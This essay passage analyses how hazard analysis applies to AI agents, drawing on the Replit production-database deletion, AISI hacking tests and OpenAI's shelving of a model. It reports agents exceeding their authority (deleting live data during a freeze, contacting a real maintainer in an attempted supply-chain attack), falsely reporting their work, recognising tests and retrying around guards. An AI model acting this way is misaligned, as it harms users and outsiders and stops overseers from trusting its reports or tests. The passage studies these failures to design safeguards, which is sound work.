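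Severity is harder to compare. ISO's severity classes for cars run from no injuries to injuries that people probably won't survive, but there is no such scale for deleted profiles, invented people and a misleading test report. Lemkin asked the agent to rate what it had done on a 100-point scale. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss", although the data had been restored.

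Neon, the company that hosted Replit's databases, typically kept their history for up to seven days. If Lemkin had believed the agent and waited two weeks, he might have found nothing left to restore. The severity of the deletion therefore depended partly on what the agent said afterward, unlike the severity of an injury caused by a car.

Customers can rate what they might lose without predicting every failure. A hospital knows that losing its patient records would be worse than losing a draft website, and can insist on stronger safeguards for the records. System-Theoretic Process Analysis begins this way. The approach works less well for harm to outsiders, whom the customer may not have thought of and the agent may affect on its own.

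### Exposure that the agent chooses

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered such a case in July 2026. It had given AI agents two hacking challenges, and in 122 attempts it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. Some targeted real people and organisations, according to passages from AISI's technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

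In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge with a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. It created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and contacted the maintainer of a real project. AISI reported that the attempts failed and that it knew of no resulting harm.

One attempt can contain several instances, so the figures do not mean that 16% of attempts went wrong. Hacking challenges also encourage this kind of behaviour far more than ordinary programming does. But the agent created the maintainer's exposure by looking for another route. Nobody had put the maintainer into the test, so a list of the test's conditions would not have included the maintainer.

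Cars also affect their own exposure, since one routed along motorways follows more lorries. But a car has to stay on the road, so a count of the objects there remains useful for the next model of car. The number of outside systems an agent contacts depends partly on its skill and persistence, so a count made with one agent may be far too low for a more capable successor.

Developers can address this by limiting what an agent can reach, for instance by allowing it to connect only to approved sites. At Replit, the company's design rather than the agent had put live data within reach, and separate databases removed most of that exposure at once. Blocking works less well when the agent needs the same site that creates the exposure. Programmers use GitHub every day, so an agent without it would be much less useful, but an agent with access can contact the people who maintain the code there.

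### Do the tests represent use?

Language models can detect signs of a test without anyone intending it, whereas a car brakes the same way on a test track as on a public road unless someone has programmed it to recognise the track. In 2026, Anthropic reported signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Because that figure comes from training, the share of safety tests that a model recognises could be much higher or lower.

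OpenAI accepts that this weakens its evidence. In September 2026 it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advised readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

Test results can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises when it is being tested. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 test runs can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But suppose the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Then only the other 300 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the upper bound on that failure rate rises to about 1%. The developer would not know that this correction was needed, or how large to make it.

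An agent may also make the opposite mistake of believing that a real situation is an exercise, and do things it would avoid if it knew the targets were real. AISI could not tell how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people. Making tests more realistic does not help with this, and could make the mistake more likely if models learn that realistic situations are often tests.

Developers can replay real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT, so that a model has fewer clues that it is being tested. They can also test the safeguards separately from the agent. A database that blocks deletion commands will block them whether or not the agent suspects a test. These safeguard tests cover only the actions that the safeguards control, so they would not show whether an agent reports its work honestly.

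### Does the system stay the same?

Waymo's evidence about school buses became outdated when it released new software. Replit's agent can run on a different model from one task to the next. According to Real Python, Replit can choose the model for each task automatically, and it always does so on the free plan. Customers on some paid plans can select a fixed model.

The agent also changes as it works. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the service saves the conversation and an "agent memory" of the project and the user's preferences along with the code. After 100 hours of work, an agent has a long history that no test before release included. McDermid and colleagues add that users can adapt general-purpose models after release, so the developer may not know which system is in use.

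Bloomfield and Rushby explain why aviation can manage with far less testing than its safety targets seem to require. A single system would have to run for about 115,000 years to show by testing alone that a critical failure occurs no more than once in a billion hours. If engineers already understand a design well enough to be 95% confident that it has no dangerous faults, a failure-free test supports confidence in about ten times as many further hours. A manufacturer can start with a few aircraft and use each year's experience to justify the next, larger fleet.

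Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this multiplier applies to AI systems, because it depends on a near-complete understanding of the design. Without the multiplier, engineers have only Littlewood and Wright's even odds that a system will run without failure for as long again as it already has. If an agent has worked for 10,000 hours without a serious failure, a service running 1,000 copies at once will complete the next 10,000 hours in ten hours. Changing the model weakens even that prediction.

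Companies can reduce the problem by using the same model version for important work, recording which version performed each action, and repeating key tests after every change. Simple guards, such as a ban on writing to a database, also help because they stay in force when the model changes. But companies cannot keep constant the projects and instructions that their customers bring, which also affect the agent's behavior.

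### Does the system adapt to the analysis?

Hazard analysts usually assume that the system does not react to being analysed. A wet road, for example, does not change when an engineer lists it as a hazard. People do adapt, and drivers who trust a warning system may pay less attention, but researchers can usually study that as a fairly stable habit.

An agent may adapt within a single task, as one did when it ran scripts from a folder it had been told not to read. An agent's behaviour may also change with its beliefs about graders, as o3's did, and an analyst's own test can create or remove those beliefs.

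Repeated attempts make layered safeguards less effective. Suppose an agent tries to change live data in 1 of 10,000 sessions, and a guard lets 1 in 1,000 attempts through. If the agent stops after one refusal, it changes live data in 1 of 10 million sessions. If it tries 100 different ways, and each has the same chance of working, at least one succeeds about 10% of the time, so it changes live data in about 1 of 100,000 sessions. An engineer who had tested the guard only against single attempts would underestimate the rate by a factor of about 100.

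Developers can borrow habits from security engineers, who have long dealt with opponents who respond to defences. They can end a session after the first refusal, keep logs that the agent cannot edit, and assume that it will look for other routes. However, many refusals result from harmless misunderstandings, so ending the session each time would interrupt ordinary work.

There is no good evidence that Replit's agent adapted in this way or deliberately deceived Lemkin. But its false answer about the rollback caused a similar problem for anyone investigating, because the agent was both the system under investigation and the main source of information about the incident. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the answer.

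### Which safeguards would have helped Lemkin

Separate databases for development and production would almost certainly have prevented this deletion, regardless of why the agent ran the command or whether it understood the freeze. Identifying this safeguard did not require an advanced method. Replit users had asked for it in an undated forum thread, *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD*, when the service did not directly support it. SaaStr writes that it never imagined development and production would share a database. In STPA's terms, the user's process model was wrong, and the service did not correct it.

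| Safeguard | Effect on the July 2025 incident | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | Keeps the agent's commands away from live data | Changes that reach live data when the customer publishes |
| A small domain for each task | Prevents the deletion if the task does not need the database and software enforces the limit | Tasks that do need the database |
| Planning-only mode | Lets Lemkin talk to the agent during the freeze without risk | Any work in the normal mode |
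| Rollback, with correct information about it | Makes recovery quicker | Losses discovered too late, and harm outside the database |
| Field monitoring | Warns Replit of the deletion, and perhaps of earlier trouble | The first case of an irreversible action |
| Safety case | Makes someone show that the agent cannot reach live data | A false claim that nobody checks |

The separation between the development and live databases still has gaps. When customers publish an app, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database also apply to the live one, so if the agent has removed a column, publishing can remove it from live records too. Replit's software flags changes that could delete data and waits for the customer's approval, so the safeguard depends on whether the customer understands the warning.

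Some customers also want the old arrangement back. In a forum thread called *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one customer calls the separation annoying during rapid development. Others suggest pointing the live app at the development database, or asking the agent to write a script that copies data between the two. If users adopt workarounds like these for convenience, a permission limit no longer works.

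Limits on irreversible actions can be less annoying, because they let the agent keep working as long as someone can undo the result. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days before deleting it permanently. However, its current rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, and customers have to restore live data through a separate procedure. Neither the retention period nor the restore procedure can undo sending an email or making a customer record public, so those actions need approval beforehand.

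Planning-only mode would have let users discuss changes without the agent acting on them, but it would not have enforced a freeze on an agent in its normal mode. Lemkin reported on July 20 that the agent broke a new freeze within seconds. After Replit announced its changes, SaaStr still considered a true code freeze impossible to enforce.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Writing one might have drawn attention to the shared database before any customer lost data. British nuclear operators adopted the approach in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. AI companies have begun to write safety cases about their models' dangerous capabilities, mostly without reference to a specific application. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes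 combining these arguments with one about the whole system in which a model works.

For Replit, the model-level argument might be that the agent usually obeys a freeze, with test results as evidence. The application-level argument would be that live data is safe even when the agent disobeys. An engineer looking for evidence that the data was safe would have found that the agent had direct access to the live database. Tests of the model could not have revealed this, because the access was not a property of the model.

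Habli and colleagues acknowledge little robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer. A review after the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006 showed how safety cases can become a paperwork exercise. If a company had written "development and live data are separate" in its safety case without checking, the two would still have shared a database.

Field monitoring could supply some of the missing numbers. McDermid and colleagues suggest that, where harm requires several safeguards to fail, developers could count each time a safeguard is triggered as an incident. Replit could count how often agents try to change live data and are refused. Such attempts should be far more common than successful deletions, so the company would learn about a risky new model sooner. But the count would include only actions that someone thought to block, so it would not measure unknown hazards.

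### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra without a harm rate

A company still has to decide whether to release a model when it can't calculate how much harm the model will cause. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

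*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that an AI system did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the authorised scope of a task and the other of how it reported what it had done. Lemkin made two similar complaints about Replit's agent, which acted during a freeze and then gave a false account.

The reports give reasons for the decision but no harm rate, such as the expected number of unauthorised deletions per million tasks. Estimating such a rate would require an exposure figure for all the work customers might give the model, and nobody has one. OpenAI could still compare the model with its predecessor on the same tests, because much of the uncertainty about exposure applies to both models.

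A comparison with the previous model is a weaker standard than an acceptance criterion. It assumes that the previous model was safe enough, and that both models recognise tests about equally often. Small increases can also add up. If a company accepted a 10% rise in misbehaviour with each release because it could be measurement noise, the rate would almost double after seven releases.

The decision still seems reasonable. OpenAI had evidence that two kinds of behaviour had become worse, and both make other safeguards less effective. When an agent exceeds its authority, safety depends more on permission limits, and when it misreports its actions, monitoring and recovery become harder. A company can conclude that a model with both problems is worse than the one it already sells without knowing the precise rate of harm.

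Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. California could point to cones, cars and a count of incidents when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. A regulator reviewing OpenAI's judgement would need the test results and the threshold, and would then have to decide how much the tests can reveal about the model's behaviour in use, given that the model may recognise them as tests.
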